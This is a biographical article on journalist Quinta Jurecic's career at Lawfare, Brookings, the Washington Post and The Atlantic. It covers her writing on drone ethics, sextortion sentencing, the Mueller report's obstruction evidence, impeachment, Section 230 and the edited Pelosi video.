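# The career of Quinta Jurecic: the Washington Post, Lawfare, Brookings and The Atlantic

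## Education and first research at Lawfare and Brookings, 2015 to 2017

Quinta Jurecic is an American journalist who writes about politics, democracy, the rule of law and the internet. She is a staff writer at The Atlantic magazine, which hired her in 2025. Before that, she spent most of nine years at Lawfare, an online publication, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, interrupted by five months as an editorial writer at the Washington Post.

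Jurecic's curriculum vitae (*Quinta Jurecic*, Brookings) dates her posts up to May 2021. Short biographies from Lawfare (*Quinta Jurecic*) and Seton Hall Law (*Quinta Jurecic*, 2025) cover her move to The Atlantic.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 to July 2017 | Research assistant | Brookings |
| July 2016 to August 2017 | Associate editor | Lawfare |
| July 2017 to April 2018 | Research analyst | Brookings |
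| August 2017 to January 2018 | Editorial writer | Washington Post |
| January to April 2018 | Deputy managing editor | Lawfare |
| April 2018 to May 2021 | Managing editor | Lawfare |
| May 2018 to 2025 | Contributing writer | The Atlantic |
| August to December 2019 | Adjunct professor | Georgetown School of Foreign Service |
| May 2021 to 2025 at the latest | Fellow, Governance Studies | Brookings |
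| May 2021 to 2025 at the latest | Senior editor | Lawfare |
| Since 2025 | Staff writer | The Atlantic |

Jurecic held jobs at Lawfare and Brookings at the same time, and her CV also lists her as a research analyst at Brookings throughout her months at the Washington Post.

Lawfare is a non-profit publication on national security, law and policy. Two law professors, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith, founded it with Benjamin Wittes in September 2010. It began as a blog about the legal disputes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, such as those over detention at Guantánamo and drone strikes. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with Brookings. Wittes was Lawfare's editor-in-chief and a senior fellow in Governance Studies, the Brookings programme on American government and politics. In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021) recall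 that their first readers were a fairly small group of government lawyers. The site had a conservative reputation in those years because so much of its writing argued that a state can legally be at war with a terrorist group. Jurecic's first contributions, in 2015, were about moral philosophy.

### Dirty hands and drones

She had just earned a BA in Government at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, with High Honors and University Honors, the university's highest award. Her honours thesis was *Records of Anguish: Democracy, Dirty Hands, and the Myth of the Tragic Politician*. All five Lawfare pieces on her CV from August 2015 to January 2016 are about drone warfare or Barack Obama's conscience, and they seem to continue the thesis's themes.

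Philosophers use "dirty hands" to describe the problem of a leader who can prevent a disaster only by doing something wrong in itself, such as lying to the public or ordering a killing. People who believe in dirty hands think the leader should act, and will have done wrong by acting. They reject both the view that the good end makes the act right, which would leave nothing to feel guilty about, and the view that the act stays wrong and the leader must refuse.

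The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in 1973 in *Political Action*, which starts from a disagreement between two philosophers. Thomas Nagel had suggested that a person can face a choice in which both courses are wrong, and R. B. Brandt had replied that this could not happen, since there were guidelines to follow and calculations to make. Walzer's politician does what is necessary and then feels guilty, and the guilt is evidence of a decent character. In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris traces this idea through later writers, who also see a leader's disquiet as a safeguard, because someone who feels that a necessary act is still wrong is less likely to accept the intolerable happily. The word "myth" in Jurecic's subtitle suggests that she had doubts about this picture of the guilty leader, and she explains them in her Lawfare essays.

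Obama's officials often described the drone programme as "legal, ethical, and wise". Lawfare had written a lot about whether it was legal and wise but less about whether it was ethical, so Jurecic (2015) surveyed the literature on the ethics for its readers in *Moral Theory and Drone Warfare*. Much of that literature is about risk. The legal scholar Paul Kahn held that combatants may injure each other only because each is in danger from the other, and a drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger. Jeff McMahan's work offers a reply, since he holds that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to fight at all, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe them an equal chance. Bradley Jay Strawser goes further and argues that commanders in a just operation have a duty to use drones, because drones keep their own soldiers safe. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps worry that a democratic leader can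 carry on a war without public support if few of the country's own people die and the war costs little money.

Jurecic also repeats a point Wittes liked to make, that many objections to drones are really objections to targeted killing with any weapon. The last work in her survey is by Stephen de Wijze, who analyzes targeted killing as a case of dirty hands, an act that is both justified and reprehensible.

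That October, Jurecic (2015) made her own argument in *Obama's Moral Muse*, which compares Obama with Creon, the king in French playwright Jean Anouilh's 1944 version of the Antigone story. Creon leaves a traitor's corpse to rot and condemns his niece, Antigone, for burying it. Sophocles portrays him as a brittle tyrant, while Anouilh makes him a tired, sensitive man who does the same things because somebody has to govern. Jurecic compares Creon's speeches with Obama's Nobel address and his 2013 speech on civilian deaths from drone strikes, and the likeness is uncomfortably close.

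She criticises the audience as much as the president. She argues that a huge bureaucracy ran the drone programme, yet journalists kept focusing on Obama's conscience, and that seeing a suitably anguished president let citizens avoid being upset themselves. She ends with an awkward detail from the reporter Scott Shane. Obama had called the decision to target Anwar al-Awlaki, the cleric turned terrorist at the centre of Shane's book, "an easy one".

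Jurecic (2016), in *Obama's Legacy*, turns a literary reading of the president's manner into an argument about institutions. She draws on *Power Wars*, the journalist Charlie Savage's book on Obama's national security lawyers, who in Savage's telling wrote hundred-page memos to reach conclusions that George W. Bush's lawyers had reached in two pages. Jurecic treats those memos as anguish in institutional form and asks what the anguish changed. She finds only two clear cases in the book, few for seven years. Legal considerations forced the administration to let a Hezbollah operative held in Iraq go free, and legal disputes seem to have dissuaded it from targeting members of the Somali group al-Shabaab who had no tie to al-Qaeda.

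Goldsmith had already objected in print to this kind of scorekeeping. He wrote that lawyers stop many operations in a phone call or a preliminary meeting, and that officials never propose others because they know the answer will be no, so reporters cannot count them. Jurecic quotes him at length and does not dispute this, but she concludes that if good process is invisible, the public cannot tell it from bad process and can judge only by the president's display of pain. She saw the White House using that display as a substitute for transparency.

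The timing of the administration's efforts supports Jurecic's argument. Obama's aides hurried to write rules for drone strikes in 2012, when Mitt Romney might have won the presidency, and they were discussing new openness again in late 2015, with another election coming. They saw more need for checks on the next president than on their own. This is the strongest part of the argument because it does not depend on whether Obama's anguish was sincere. A safeguard that relies on one president's character ends when he leaves office, and in January 2016 Donald Trump was leading the Republican polls.

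Jurecic returned to the subject in October in *Obama's Term-End Thoughts on Targeted Killing* (Jurecic, 2016), and she kept using its vocabulary afterwards. Her page at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, lists a later essay, "The Anguish of the Necessary Lie", on the strained relationship between truth and politics. The necessary lie is a textbook case of dirty hands. In Anouilh's *Antigone*, for example, Creon has no idea which brother's body he buried with honours, but he lets Thebes believe that he does.

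### The sextortion reports

On 11 May 2016 Brookings published two reports on sextortion by Wittes, Cody Poplin, Jurecic and Clara Spera. Jurecic's CV dates both of her first jobs from July, so she was not yet on the staff of Lawfare or Brookings. *Closing the sextortion sentencing gap* (Wittes, Poplin and colleagues, 2016) describes both her and Spera as "a contributor to the Lawfare blog". Poplin was the research assistant at Brookings.

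Sextortion means coercing someone into sexual acts or images by threatening to release intimate material. The empirical report, Brookings' *Sextortion*, opens with the case of Luis Mijangos, a Californian who tricked women and girls into downloading software that gave him access to their files, keystrokes and webcams. He then threatened to publish intimate material unless they made more. Investigators found files from 129 computers and roughly 230 people, 44 of them minors. There was no specific crime of sextortion, so Mijangos pleaded guilty to one count each of computer hacking and wiretapping and was sentenced to six years in prison.

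The four authors wanted to know how many such cases there were, but neither the FBI nor the activist groups they asked had figures. They therefore searched news databases covering all fifty states and the District of Columbia, as well as a database of legal opinions, for "sextortion" and related terms, and obtained court papers where they could. They counted only cases in which someone used a computer network to demand sexual activity. They excluded coercion that took place wholly offline and blackmail for money, such as that by a Philippine ring that filmed victims in sexual video chats and charged up to $2,000 for silence.

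By 18 April 2016 they had 78 cases: 63 federal, 12 from state courts, and one each from Israel, Mexico and the Netherlands. Wittes (2016) presents those figures in a set of slides, *Sextortion*, under the heading "Sextortion is Common". A search of this kind cannot really establish that sextortion is common, because it finds only prosecutions that somebody reported or described in the right words. The authors were sure they had missed many.

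Every perpetrator was male. The victims were all minors in 55 cases and included both minors and adults in 14. In nine cases, all the identified victims were adults, nearly all of them women. Only 15 cases involved hacking of the kind Mijangos used. In 65, the offender manipulated the victim through social media, often by posing as someone else.

The authorities had identified 1,397 victims. To estimate the total, the authors converted prosecutors' descriptions into numbers. If "numerous" victims means 20 and "hundreds" means 100, the total is about 3,200. If "numerous" means 50 and "hundreds" at least 200, it passes 5,200. In a further 28 cases, prosecutors had named only a victim or two and offered no estimate, though the offender seemed to have been indiscriminate. For these, the authors used a multiplier of 4.6, the average ratio of estimated to identified victims in other cases, which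 added as many as 1,500 people. Their published range was 3,000 to 6,500. They fairly called this back-of-the-envelope work and said they had often taken prosecutors' allegations as true, so the count of 1,397 is more reliable than the estimate.

The finding about sentences needs less guesswork:

| Victims in the case | Median sentence | Mean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Minors involved (life sentences left out) | 288 months | 369 months |
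| Adults only | 40 months | 38 months |

Federal child pornography laws carry much longer terms than the laws on stalking, extortion or hacking, and prosecutors cannot use them when every victim is an adult. This explains the twenty-year gap between sentences in cases with child victims and those with only adult victims. The 40-month median for adult cases is based on only nine cases and could easily move by a year or two, but that would not close the gap. State courts were lenient too, even where the victims were children. Brookings' companion report, *Closing the sextortion sentencing gap*, begins by comparing Joseph Simone, a Rhode Island wrestling coach who prosecutors estimated had exploited at least 22 boys, with Joshua Blankenship, who targeted a single girl in Maryland. The empirical report records a three-year sentence for a man with up to 22 boys as victims.

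In *Sextortion*, a summary for Lawfare, Wittes, Poplin and colleagues (2016) proposed a federal crime of sextortion, which they said Congress could assemble from elements of existing federal laws on sexual abuse, extortion, child pornography and abusive sexual contact. They gave practical reasons for making it federal. Federal prosecutors were already bringing most of the cases, 49 of the 78 had significant interstate elements, and in 16 the offender had a victim in another country. They argued that a federal statute would also compensate for weak state laws, and that judges would no longer have to treat the coercion of an adult woman as a kind of computer intrusion.

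The Justice Department told Congress in April 2016 that sextortion was the fastest-growing threat to children. Wittes and colleagues welcomed the attention but objected that the department had left out adults. Lawmakers have since kept much of the focus on children. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, an offender who sextorts a minor faces a maximum of two and a half years, according to Daily Citizen's *Senate Introduces 3 Bills Targeting Sextortion*, a campaign group's news report. That December, a senator introduced a tougher bill, S. 3398 (Bill Sponsor, *Stop Sextortion Act*, 2025). It would raise the maximum to ten years by amending the law on child sexual abuse material, so it would not help the adult victims whose cases had produced the lightest sentences in 2016.

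### The presidential oath

In July 2016 Jurecic became a research assistant at Brookings and an associate editor at Lawfare. That autumn she wrote about clemency for Edward Snowden, about an episode on sextortion in the television series *Black Mirror*, and, with Wittes, about Trump's movement as a case of radicalisation. Trump's election made the question she had put to Obama's admirers in January a practical one. Her first Lawfare essay after the vote, published on 14 November, was titled "Does Presidential Moral Reflection Matter? We're About to Find Out."

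Nine days later she published "On Bullshit and the Oath of Office: The 'LOL Nothing Matters' Presidency". The title echoes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who knows the truth and hides it, from the bullshitter, who does not care what the truth is. The distinction matters because an oath means something only if the person swearing it is sincere. In January 2017, a week after the inauguration, she took up the question in the Washington Post, asking whether a president who disregards the truth could uphold his oath of office.

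In March, Jurecic and Wittes wrote two essays about the people who had to deal with Trump, rather than about Trump himself. "What Happens When We Don't Believe the President's Oath?" appeared on 3 March, and "The Revolt of the Judges", with a subtitle about a judiciary that does not trust the oath, followed on 16 March. This subject is more useful for a law publication because judges leave a written record of how far they defer to a president, while nobody can inspect his sincerity. On 26 March Jurecic, writing alone, asked whether the Justice Department had just admitted doubts of its own, and by June she was writing about "A New Jurisprudence for an Oathless Presidency".

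## Editorial writer at the Washington Post, then managing editor of Lawfare, 2017 to 2021

On 2 August 2017, Lawfare advertised for a temporary replacement for Jurecic, its associate editor, who would start a leave of absence in two weeks and be away until the end of the year. In the advertisement, *Temporary Editorial Position at Lawfare*, Wittes (2017) described the job as entry-level and "super-demanding". The associate editor edited and published regular contributors' posts, reviewed outside submissions, and chose what to highlight each day on the front page and on social media. The job also included doing research for Wittes and managing his scheduling, events and media requests.

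Wittes added that the past few months had been unusually hectic. Jurecic's CV lists nine Lawfare pieces from May 2017. That month Trump fired James Comey, the FBI director, and the Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller as special counsel to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election.

### Unsigned editorials and signed op-eds

Jurecic spent her leave writing editorials for the Washington Post. An unsigned editorial states the view of the newspaper as an institution. In 2020, three years after her stint, the Post explained how it arrives at that view. Members of an editorial board debate it, taking into account the paper's past positions. Every editorial is based on original reporting, but the newsroom's reporters and editors do not take part in the debate. The board then had twelve members, including a cartoonist, and most had a speciality such as education or economic policy.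 Another thirteen people from the opinion section joined the debates.

Readers therefore cannot tell which editorials Jurecic wrote. According to her CV, she concentrated on law and national politics, but a colleague could have written any given editorial on those subjects. Even the editorials she wrote expressed the board's opinion.

It is also unclear whether she sat on the Post's editorial board. Her CV gives her title as "Editorial Writer", while a byline note on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes her as "currently serving as a member of the Post editorial board". Both may be right, since several board members in 2020 were writers with their own subjects. But non-members also took part in the board's debates, so the CV's more modest title is safer.

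The six op-eds she signed that autumn are better evidence of what interested her:

| Date in 2017 | Title |
|---|---|
| 10 October | "Robert Mueller can't save us" |
| 21 October | "John Kelly's politics of grief in the public sphere" |
| 3 November | "Facebook, Twitter, and Google put our ugliness on the market" |
| 4 December | "For President Trump, the truth is beside the point" |
| 17 December | "Trump should face harassment allegations under oath" |
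| 31 December | "The Trump administration's disturbing fight to stop teenagers from getting abortions" |

Several of these pieces continue Jurecic's earlier work. Before writing about Kelly, Trump's chief of staff, she had written about another kind of public feeling in her essays on Obama's anguish. In the two op-eds on truth and oaths, she returned to the questions she had raised after the 2016 election.

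"Robert Mueller can't save us" went against the mood among Trump's opponents. Jurecic (2020) later recalled in *Did Mueller Fail?* that Mueller votive candles and "It's Mueller Time" T-shirts were popular early in the investigation. In February 2018 she wrote another op-ed for the Post with a similar title, "Institutions Can't Save America From Trump".

The title of the November piece on Facebook, Twitter and Google suggests that she objected to what the companies sell as well as what they allow, and the word "our" suggests that she did not excuse their users. The following year, she took up the law of online platforms with the legal scholar Danielle Citron.

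### Running Lawfare

Jurecic returned to Lawfare as deputy managing editor in January 2018, during a dispute over a secret memo. Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had accused the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers in the Russia investigation. Between 20 January and 2 February, she wrote or co-wrote five Lawfare pieces about Nunes and his memo. She became managing editor in April.

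Lawfare's managing editor runs the daily commissioning, editing and publishing. When the site announced its first managing editor, Wells Bennett, Wittes explained that the people behind it had been surprised to have a media operation that needed so much day-to-day management. The site needed even more by the time Jurecic took over. *Come Work for Lawfare* (Kahn, 2018) advertised for another associate editor in April 2018. Nobody was leaving, but readership and submissions had grown so much that the existing staff wanted help.

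Jurecic kept writing while she ran the site. Her CV lists 36 Lawfare pieces for 2019, 25 of them co-written. Wittes co-wrote 17, and Susan Hennessey, the executive editor and a former lawyer at the National Security Agency, co-wrote 11. Scott R. Anderson, Margaret Taylor, Mikhaila Fogel and Jacob Schulz also wrote with her repeatedly. Many of the pieces were quick group analyses of a court filing or a hearing, often written the same day. That autumn she also taught an undergraduate seminar at Georgetown called "Writing About Law".

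### The obstruction heat map

Mueller finished his 448-page report on 22 March 2019, and the public got a redacted version on 18 April. Volume I covered Russian interference and Volume II covered whether Trump had obstructed justice. Lawfare had been preparing its readers since February, when Jurecic and three colleagues published "Four Principles for Reading the Mueller Report". In April, she and Wittes wrote a memo to the press on how not to "screw up" the coverage.

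Late on the evening the Mueller report was released, Jurecic and nine other Lawfare writers posted a joint analysis, *What Mueller Found on Russia and on Obstruction* (Anderson, Clark and colleagues, 2019). They reported that Mueller had found no criminal conspiracy with Russia, and had neither concluded that Trump obstructed justice nor exonerated him. Jurecic and two of the others also listed the possible acts of obstruction in *Appendix* (Clark, Grant and Jurecic, 2019).

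She also posted a quick spreadsheet on Twitter showing how Mueller seemed to rate the evidence. It attracted more attention than she expected, so she went back to the report and made a fuller version in *Obstruction of Justice in the Mueller Report* (Jurecic, 2019). She called it a heat map, a grid coloured by the strength of the evidence.

Most of the federal obstruction laws that Mueller considered have three elements in common, and prosecutors must prove all of them:

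- an obstructive act, meaning conduct that would naturally tend to impede an investigation or proceeding
- a nexus, or link, between the act and an official proceeding, such as a grand jury's inquiry
- corrupt intent

Mueller went through the evidence on each element but declined to say whether it added up to a crime. Jurecic arranged his analysis episode by episode and gave page numbers so that readers could check her. Her notes on the ten episodes come down to this:

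| Episode | Obstructive act | Nexus | Corrupt intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing Comey to drop the inquiry into Michael Flynn, the former national security adviser | Substantial evidence supports Comey's account | Trump's words suggest he knew Flynn risked prosecution | Inconclusive on whether Trump knew of Flynn's calls with the Russian ambassador at the time |
| Contacting intelligence chiefs about the Russia investigation | They did not take it as an order to interfere | It followed Comey's public confirmation of the investigation | Evidence falls short |
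| Firing Comey | Qualifies if it would naturally impede the investigation, though the FBI could carry on without him | Trump knew of the Russia and Flynn investigations | Evidence points both ways |
| Trying to fire Mueller | Qualifies if the firing would naturally obstruct the investigation; the main witness is credible | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |
| Trying to limit Mueller to future elections | Qualifies on the same condition | The grand jury was public knowledge | Substantial evidence |
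| Holding back emails about a campaign meeting with Russians at Trump Tower | Evidence falls short; this was press strategy | No proof that Trump wanted to keep them from the grand jury or Congress | Evidence falls short |
| Urging Attorney General Jeff Sessions to take back control of the investigation | Depends on whether this would naturally impede it | Depends on much the same evidence | Some evidence that Trump wanted to narrow the investigation |
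| Telling Don McGahn, the White House counsel, to deny that Trump had ordered Mueller's firing | Qualifies if it tended to stop McGahn testifying truthfully or to damage his credibility | Trump probably had the investigation in mind | Substantial evidence |
| Conduct towards Flynn, the campaign chairman Paul Manafort and a third man | Could have influenced Manafort and his jury; unclear for Flynn | Apparent for all three | Some evidence for Manafort, inconclusive for Flynn |
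| Conduct towards Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer | No proof that Trump directed Cohen's false testimony, but signs of inducements and then intimidation | Trump knew of the investigations | Some evidence, with other possible explanations |

The evidence looks strongest on the two attempts to remove or restrict Mueller and on the instruction to McGahn. Redactions hid the third man's name in the row about Manafort, and Jurecic guessed that it was Roger Stone, an old Trump adviser.

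She presented the chart as her interpretation of Mueller's interpretation, without a total or a verdict. She said that others might read the report differently and pointed readers to one person who had. She stated two legal assumptions. One was that a president can obstruct justice even by using powers the Constitution gives him, such as the power to fire officials. The other was that a key obstruction statute covers any corrupt interference with a proceeding, as Mueller believed, and not only interference with evidence. She wrote that the chart would look very different under Attorney General William Barr's view of presidential power.

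Popular Information's *Mueller's slam dunk* credited her summary and counted at least four episodes that met all three elements of obstruction, with no substantial evidence in Trump's favour. This goes a little further than her notes, in which Mueller usually says that an act "would qualify" if some condition is met. "Substantial evidence" is also a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

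In May 2019, the podcast Politics & Polls invited Jurecic to guide listeners through Volume II of the Mueller report. After Trump left office, she updated her chart with the deadline for prosecuting each act. emptywheel's *On Unrealistic Expectations for Mueller Report Obstruction Charges* praised the chart but warned that the report had not left the next administration with ready-made charges.

### The case for an impeachment inquiry

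Jurecic was much less reserved about what Congress should do. The day before the heat map appeared, Hennessey and Jurecic (2019) wrote in *The Mueller Report Demands an Impeachment Inquiry* that at least some of Trump's conduct met every element of obstruction, and that the report found no persuasive defence in some of those instances.

Hennessey and Jurecic's main argument concerns a 2000 memo by the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice. The memo forbids indicting a sitting president. Mueller thought it would also be unfair to accuse a president who could not clear his name in court. He wrote that he would have said so if the evidence had cleared Trump, and he did not say so. Hennessey and Jurecic called this result baffling, because a special counsel following Mueller's logic can exonerate a president but can never accuse one.

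The Office of Legal Counsel had argued that its rule did not put presidents above the law, because Congress could still impeach them. Hennessey and Jurecic replied that this justification failed, at least in practice, if Congress would not consider impeachment even on facts like these.

Democratic leaders worried that impeachment would rally Trump's supporters, and some preferred to concentrate on the 2020 election. Hennessey and Jurecic answered that congressional Republicans had made the same calculation when they tolerated Trump in order to win. They accepted that the Constitution does not require the House to act on every impeachable offence. They also accepted that it was still an open question whether the Senate should convict, but argued that an inquiry was the way to find out. They reminded members of Congress that they swear an oath too. Jurecic had spent 2017 asking what follows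 when nobody believes the president's oath, and she was now applying the idea to Congress, which was supposed to check him.

A month later the House had still not begun an impeachment inquiry. In *The House Is Right to Move Toward an Impeachment Inquiry*, Jurecic (2019) conceded that waiting might strengthen one charge, since Trump was refusing to cooperate with Congress and had just told McGahn not to testify. But she thought delay did more harm than good. If the conduct in the report was as grave as Democrats said, she argued, they should have begun at once, and every week they waited made impeachment look more like a political calculation.

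The Justice Department had reached the opposite view of the evidence before the public saw the report. On 24 March, two senior officials advised Barr in a memo, *Review of the Special Counsel's Report* (Engel and O'Callaghan, 2019), that the evidence would not justify prosecuting Trump even if the Constitution allowed it. Barr approved their recommendation the same day. Jurecic could not answer their reasoning in 2019 because the memo became public only in August 2022 (Han, 2022, *2019 Trump Obstruction of Justice Memo Released*).

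Engel and O'Callaghan apply the standard for a criminal conviction, so Trump gets the benefit of every doubt. They note that nearly all the obstruction cases Mueller cited involved both tampering with evidence, witnesses or jurors and an effort to hide another crime. Mueller had not established any such crime by Trump. They therefore find it more likely that Trump sincerely thought the investigation was unfair and was stopping him from governing. They add that his subordinates never carried out his orders to fire or restrict Mueller, that he could have given those orders directly, and that he did not dismiss anyone for ignoring them.

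The point about the missing crime is serious because it bears on intent in almost every episode. The point about failed orders is weaker, since the two officials admit that an unsuccessful attempt can still be obstruction, and a president who works through intermediaries may want to keep his distance. They are least convincing on McGahn. They reason that he had already given investigators his account, so Trump's request was probably about the press. But McGahn could still have become a witness at a trial, and a false denial in the files would have damaged his credibility.

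Lawfare itself published a more difficult objection. Goldsmith (2019), in *The Mueller Report's Weak Statutory Interpretation Analysis*, relied on a rule that the Supreme Court and the Justice Department apply to generally worded laws. If such a law would arguably limit the president's constitutional role, it does not cover him unless Congress expressly says so. The obstruction laws do not mention the president, so Goldsmith concluded that firing Comey could not be a crime under them, whatever Trump's motive, though they could still cover his efforts to influence witnesses such as Flynn and Manafort.

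This contradicts the first assumption behind the heat map. If Goldsmith is right, several rows drop out however strong their evidence, probably including the attempt to fire Mueller. Wittes published *In Defense of Mueller's Obstruction Theory* (2019) the next day, but began by saying that he was not calling Goldsmith's critique wrong.

But Goldsmith's objection barely weakens the case for an inquiry. He had "little trouble concluding that Trump committed impeachable offenses", because an official can deserve impeachment without having broken a criminal law. Hennessey and Jurecic had made the same legal point. Their argument would have been safer if it had relied less on the claim that Trump's conduct met every element of a crime.

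### The Report, and a second look at Mueller

Lawfare turned the 448-page document into an audio documentary called *The Report* because few people were going to read the original. Hennessey and Wittes (2019), in *Announcing a New Lawfare Podcast Series*, promised a factual and reasonably comprehensive account in a more digestible form. The first episode, on Russia's social media campaign, came out a week later. Hennessey and Wittes (2019), in *Introducing “The Report”*, said that they and the production company Goat Rodeo would tell the story through Lawfare's network of lawyers, experts and journalists.

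Neither announcement mentions Jurecic, but she had a substantial part in the series. The fifteenth and final chapter, Lawfare's *The Report Part XV*, credits Hennessey with leading the project and Jurecic with conducting the interviews. The series was built around other people's voices, so the interviews were much of the reporting.

The House eventually impeached Trump, but over his attempt to get Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. Jurecic covered that impeachment for Lawfare and in a weekly Atlantic feature with Wittes. In *Did Mueller Fail?*, published the day before the 2020 election, Jurecic wrote again about Mueller, discussing two new books by men who had worked for him. Andrew Weissmann, one of Mueller's prosecutors, thought the office had been too timid because it never subpoenaed Trump or pursued his finances.

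Jurecic agreed that the investigation had made mistakes, and that Mueller's tangled wording on obstruction had helped Barr play down the findings. But she doubted that a bolder investigation would have changed the outcome. A subpoena fight could have taken years, and the Manhattan district attorney was still in court over Trump's financial records more than a year after demanding them. She also compared the investigation with the Ukraine affair, where the central evidence was a five-page summary of a phone call that the White House itself had released. Republicans in Congress still insisted that Trump had done nothing to merit removal.

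She admitted that an inquiry in 2019 would only have brought the Senate's acquittal forward by perhaps six months. This is consistent with her earlier articles, which argued that Congress had a duty to act and never promised a conviction, but it shows how little she expected an inquiry to achieve. She thought people had asked too much of Mueller and too little of elected politicians, and that voters were the last real check on Trump.

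### The change of role in 2021

Jurecic stepped down as managing editor in May 2021. Wittes (2021), in *Welcoming Natalie Orpett*, wrote that August that she had done so "to become a Brookings fellow and take on a different role at Lawfare", as senior editor. Schulz had replaced her as managing editor. Hennessey and Taylor had joined the Biden administration, and Anderson had filled in for Hennessey as executive editor with a very short-handed staff. Orpett, a lawyer who had been Lawfare's main outside counsel, now became executive editor and took over supervision of the editorial team.

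## Work on platforms, speech and AI at Lawfare and Brookings, 2018 to 2025

Jurecic wrote mostly about Mueller and impeachment while she was managing editor, but she also wrote repeatedly about how internet companies handle what people post. Wittes later traced this interest to the sextortion reports. In March 2018 she and Citron, who studies online abuse, wrote a Lawfare article about a new sex-trafficking law. That September the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published their longer essay, *Platform Justice*.

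### Section 230 and "reasonable steps"

Content moderation means a platform's decisions about which user posts to remove, restrict or leave up. In the United States those decisions depend on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed on Twitter can sue the author of the post but not Twitter. The law also protects a service that takes posts down in good faith.

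Congress passed Section 230 because of two court rulings. In the first, a federal court compared CompuServe, an early online service that did not review posts, to a bookshop that cannot know what is in every book. In the second, a New York court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy filtered posts and had let some through. A company that moderated imperfectly was therefore worse off than one that did not moderate. The law professor Eric Goldman calls this the moderator's dilemma.

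Citron and Jurecic, in *Platform Justice*, argue that courts have read Section 230 so broadly that platforms have little reason to act on most illegal material, and victims have no way to make them. They discuss three ways to narrow the immunity:

- Deny it to services that knowingly leave up clearly unlawful content that does serious harm, as the free speech scholar Geoffrey Stone had suggested.
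- Deny it to services that intentionally solicit or induce unlawful content.
- Give it only to a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services".

The third idea, which Citron had developed with Wittes, gets the most space. Under it, a court would judge a platform's moderation as a whole, regardless of how the platform handled a particular post, and would expect different things from different kinds of companies. Citron and Jurecic describe all three ideas as starting points for discussion.

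The obvious objection is that nobody knows what "reasonable" means until a court decides. A platform usually loses little by deleting a lawful post but could be sued for leaving up an unlawful one, so a cautious company will delete both. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the existing immunity because it lets sites host users' speech without being liable for all of it, and still remove what they find objectionable. Citron and Jurecic thought a flexible standard would leave room for lawful speech. But they also asked whether their amendment would push platforms towards automated filters that remove speech a democracy needs, and suggested safeguards that companies would adopt voluntarily. That is a weak answer, because fear of lawsuits would push the same companies to remove more speech.

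Citron and Jurecic saw FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, as an example of a badly drafted exception to Section 230. It removed some of the section's protection from sites that knowingly assist, support or facilitate sex trafficking. They found the wording so unclear that it could bring back the moderator's dilemma. A site might stop checking posts so that it could deny knowing about them or, as they thought more likely, remove anything to do with sex. They also criticized FOSTA as too narrow because it did nothing about stalking, terrorist groups' use of platforms or breaches of election law. They wanted Congress to deal with these problems together.

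The rest of the essay is about automated moderation, which European governments were encouraging by threatening platforms with new laws. Citron and Jurecic thought it worked well for images of child sexual abuse. Software turns a known image into a hash, or digital fingerprint, and blocks any upload that matches. The category is clear, and experts at a single organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, control the database.

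Terrorist material is harder because companies disagree about what counts as terrorist content, and better software cannot settle that. In August 2017 YouTube introduced a machine-learning system to remove terrorist propaganda, and it also removed videos that journalists and activists had gathered as evidence of war crimes in Syria. The hate-speech detection software of 2018 could not recognise jokes, sarcasm or rebuttals, and it was less accurate on the language of women and African Americans.

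Citron and Jurecic wanted companies to keep people involved wherever automated systems made many mistakes, and to notify users whose posts they removed and give them a real chance to appeal. They also suggested hiring ombudsmen with a background in news to check what went into the hash databases.

### The Pelosi video and Facebook's deepfake policy

On 23 May 2019, edited videos of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, began to spread on Facebook. Someone had slowed down a speech so that she seemed drunk or ill. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, tweeted one of them and later deleted the tweet. Trump tweeted a different video, from Fox News, in which choppy cuts made her seem to stammer.

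Citron and Chesney had been warning about deepfakes, which are realistic false video, audio or images made with machine learning. In *About That Pelosi Video*, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) pointed out that the edited video of Pelosi had not required such technology. It was a cheapfake, misleading media made by ordinary editing. It was easy to disprove because the original recording was available, but that hardly slowed its spread. The Washington Post had published a warning hours before Giuliani and Trump sent their tweets.

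YouTube removed the Pelosi video. Facebook left it up but recommended it to fewer people and added a note that fact-checkers had found it misleading. It still got millions of views there. Chesney and colleagues wanted platforms to ban any video that would probably mislead a reasonable viewer about what a candidate had said or done, perhaps with an exception for labelled parody. But they also worried about accusations of political bias, so they wanted removal reserved for extreme cases. For most fakes, they preferred a screen, which viewers had to acknowledge before watching, where the platform itself said the video had been altered. This combination invites the accusations they worried about, because a platform that bans a type of video but leaves most examples up has to choose which ones to delete.

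They also advised every campaign to prepare for fakes by having staff to detect and debunk them and a direct line to the big platforms. Few campaigns seem to have done so. In a much later NOTUS news report, *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*, more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties said they had no emergency plans for AI deepfakes.

In January 2020, Facebook announced a new policy of removing a video only if it met two conditions, according to the text that Owen (2020) published at Nieman Lab, a journalism site. The editing had to be hard for an average person to spot and likely to make viewers think someone had said words they did not say, and the video had to be the product of AI or machine learning. Facebook exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to omit words or change their order.

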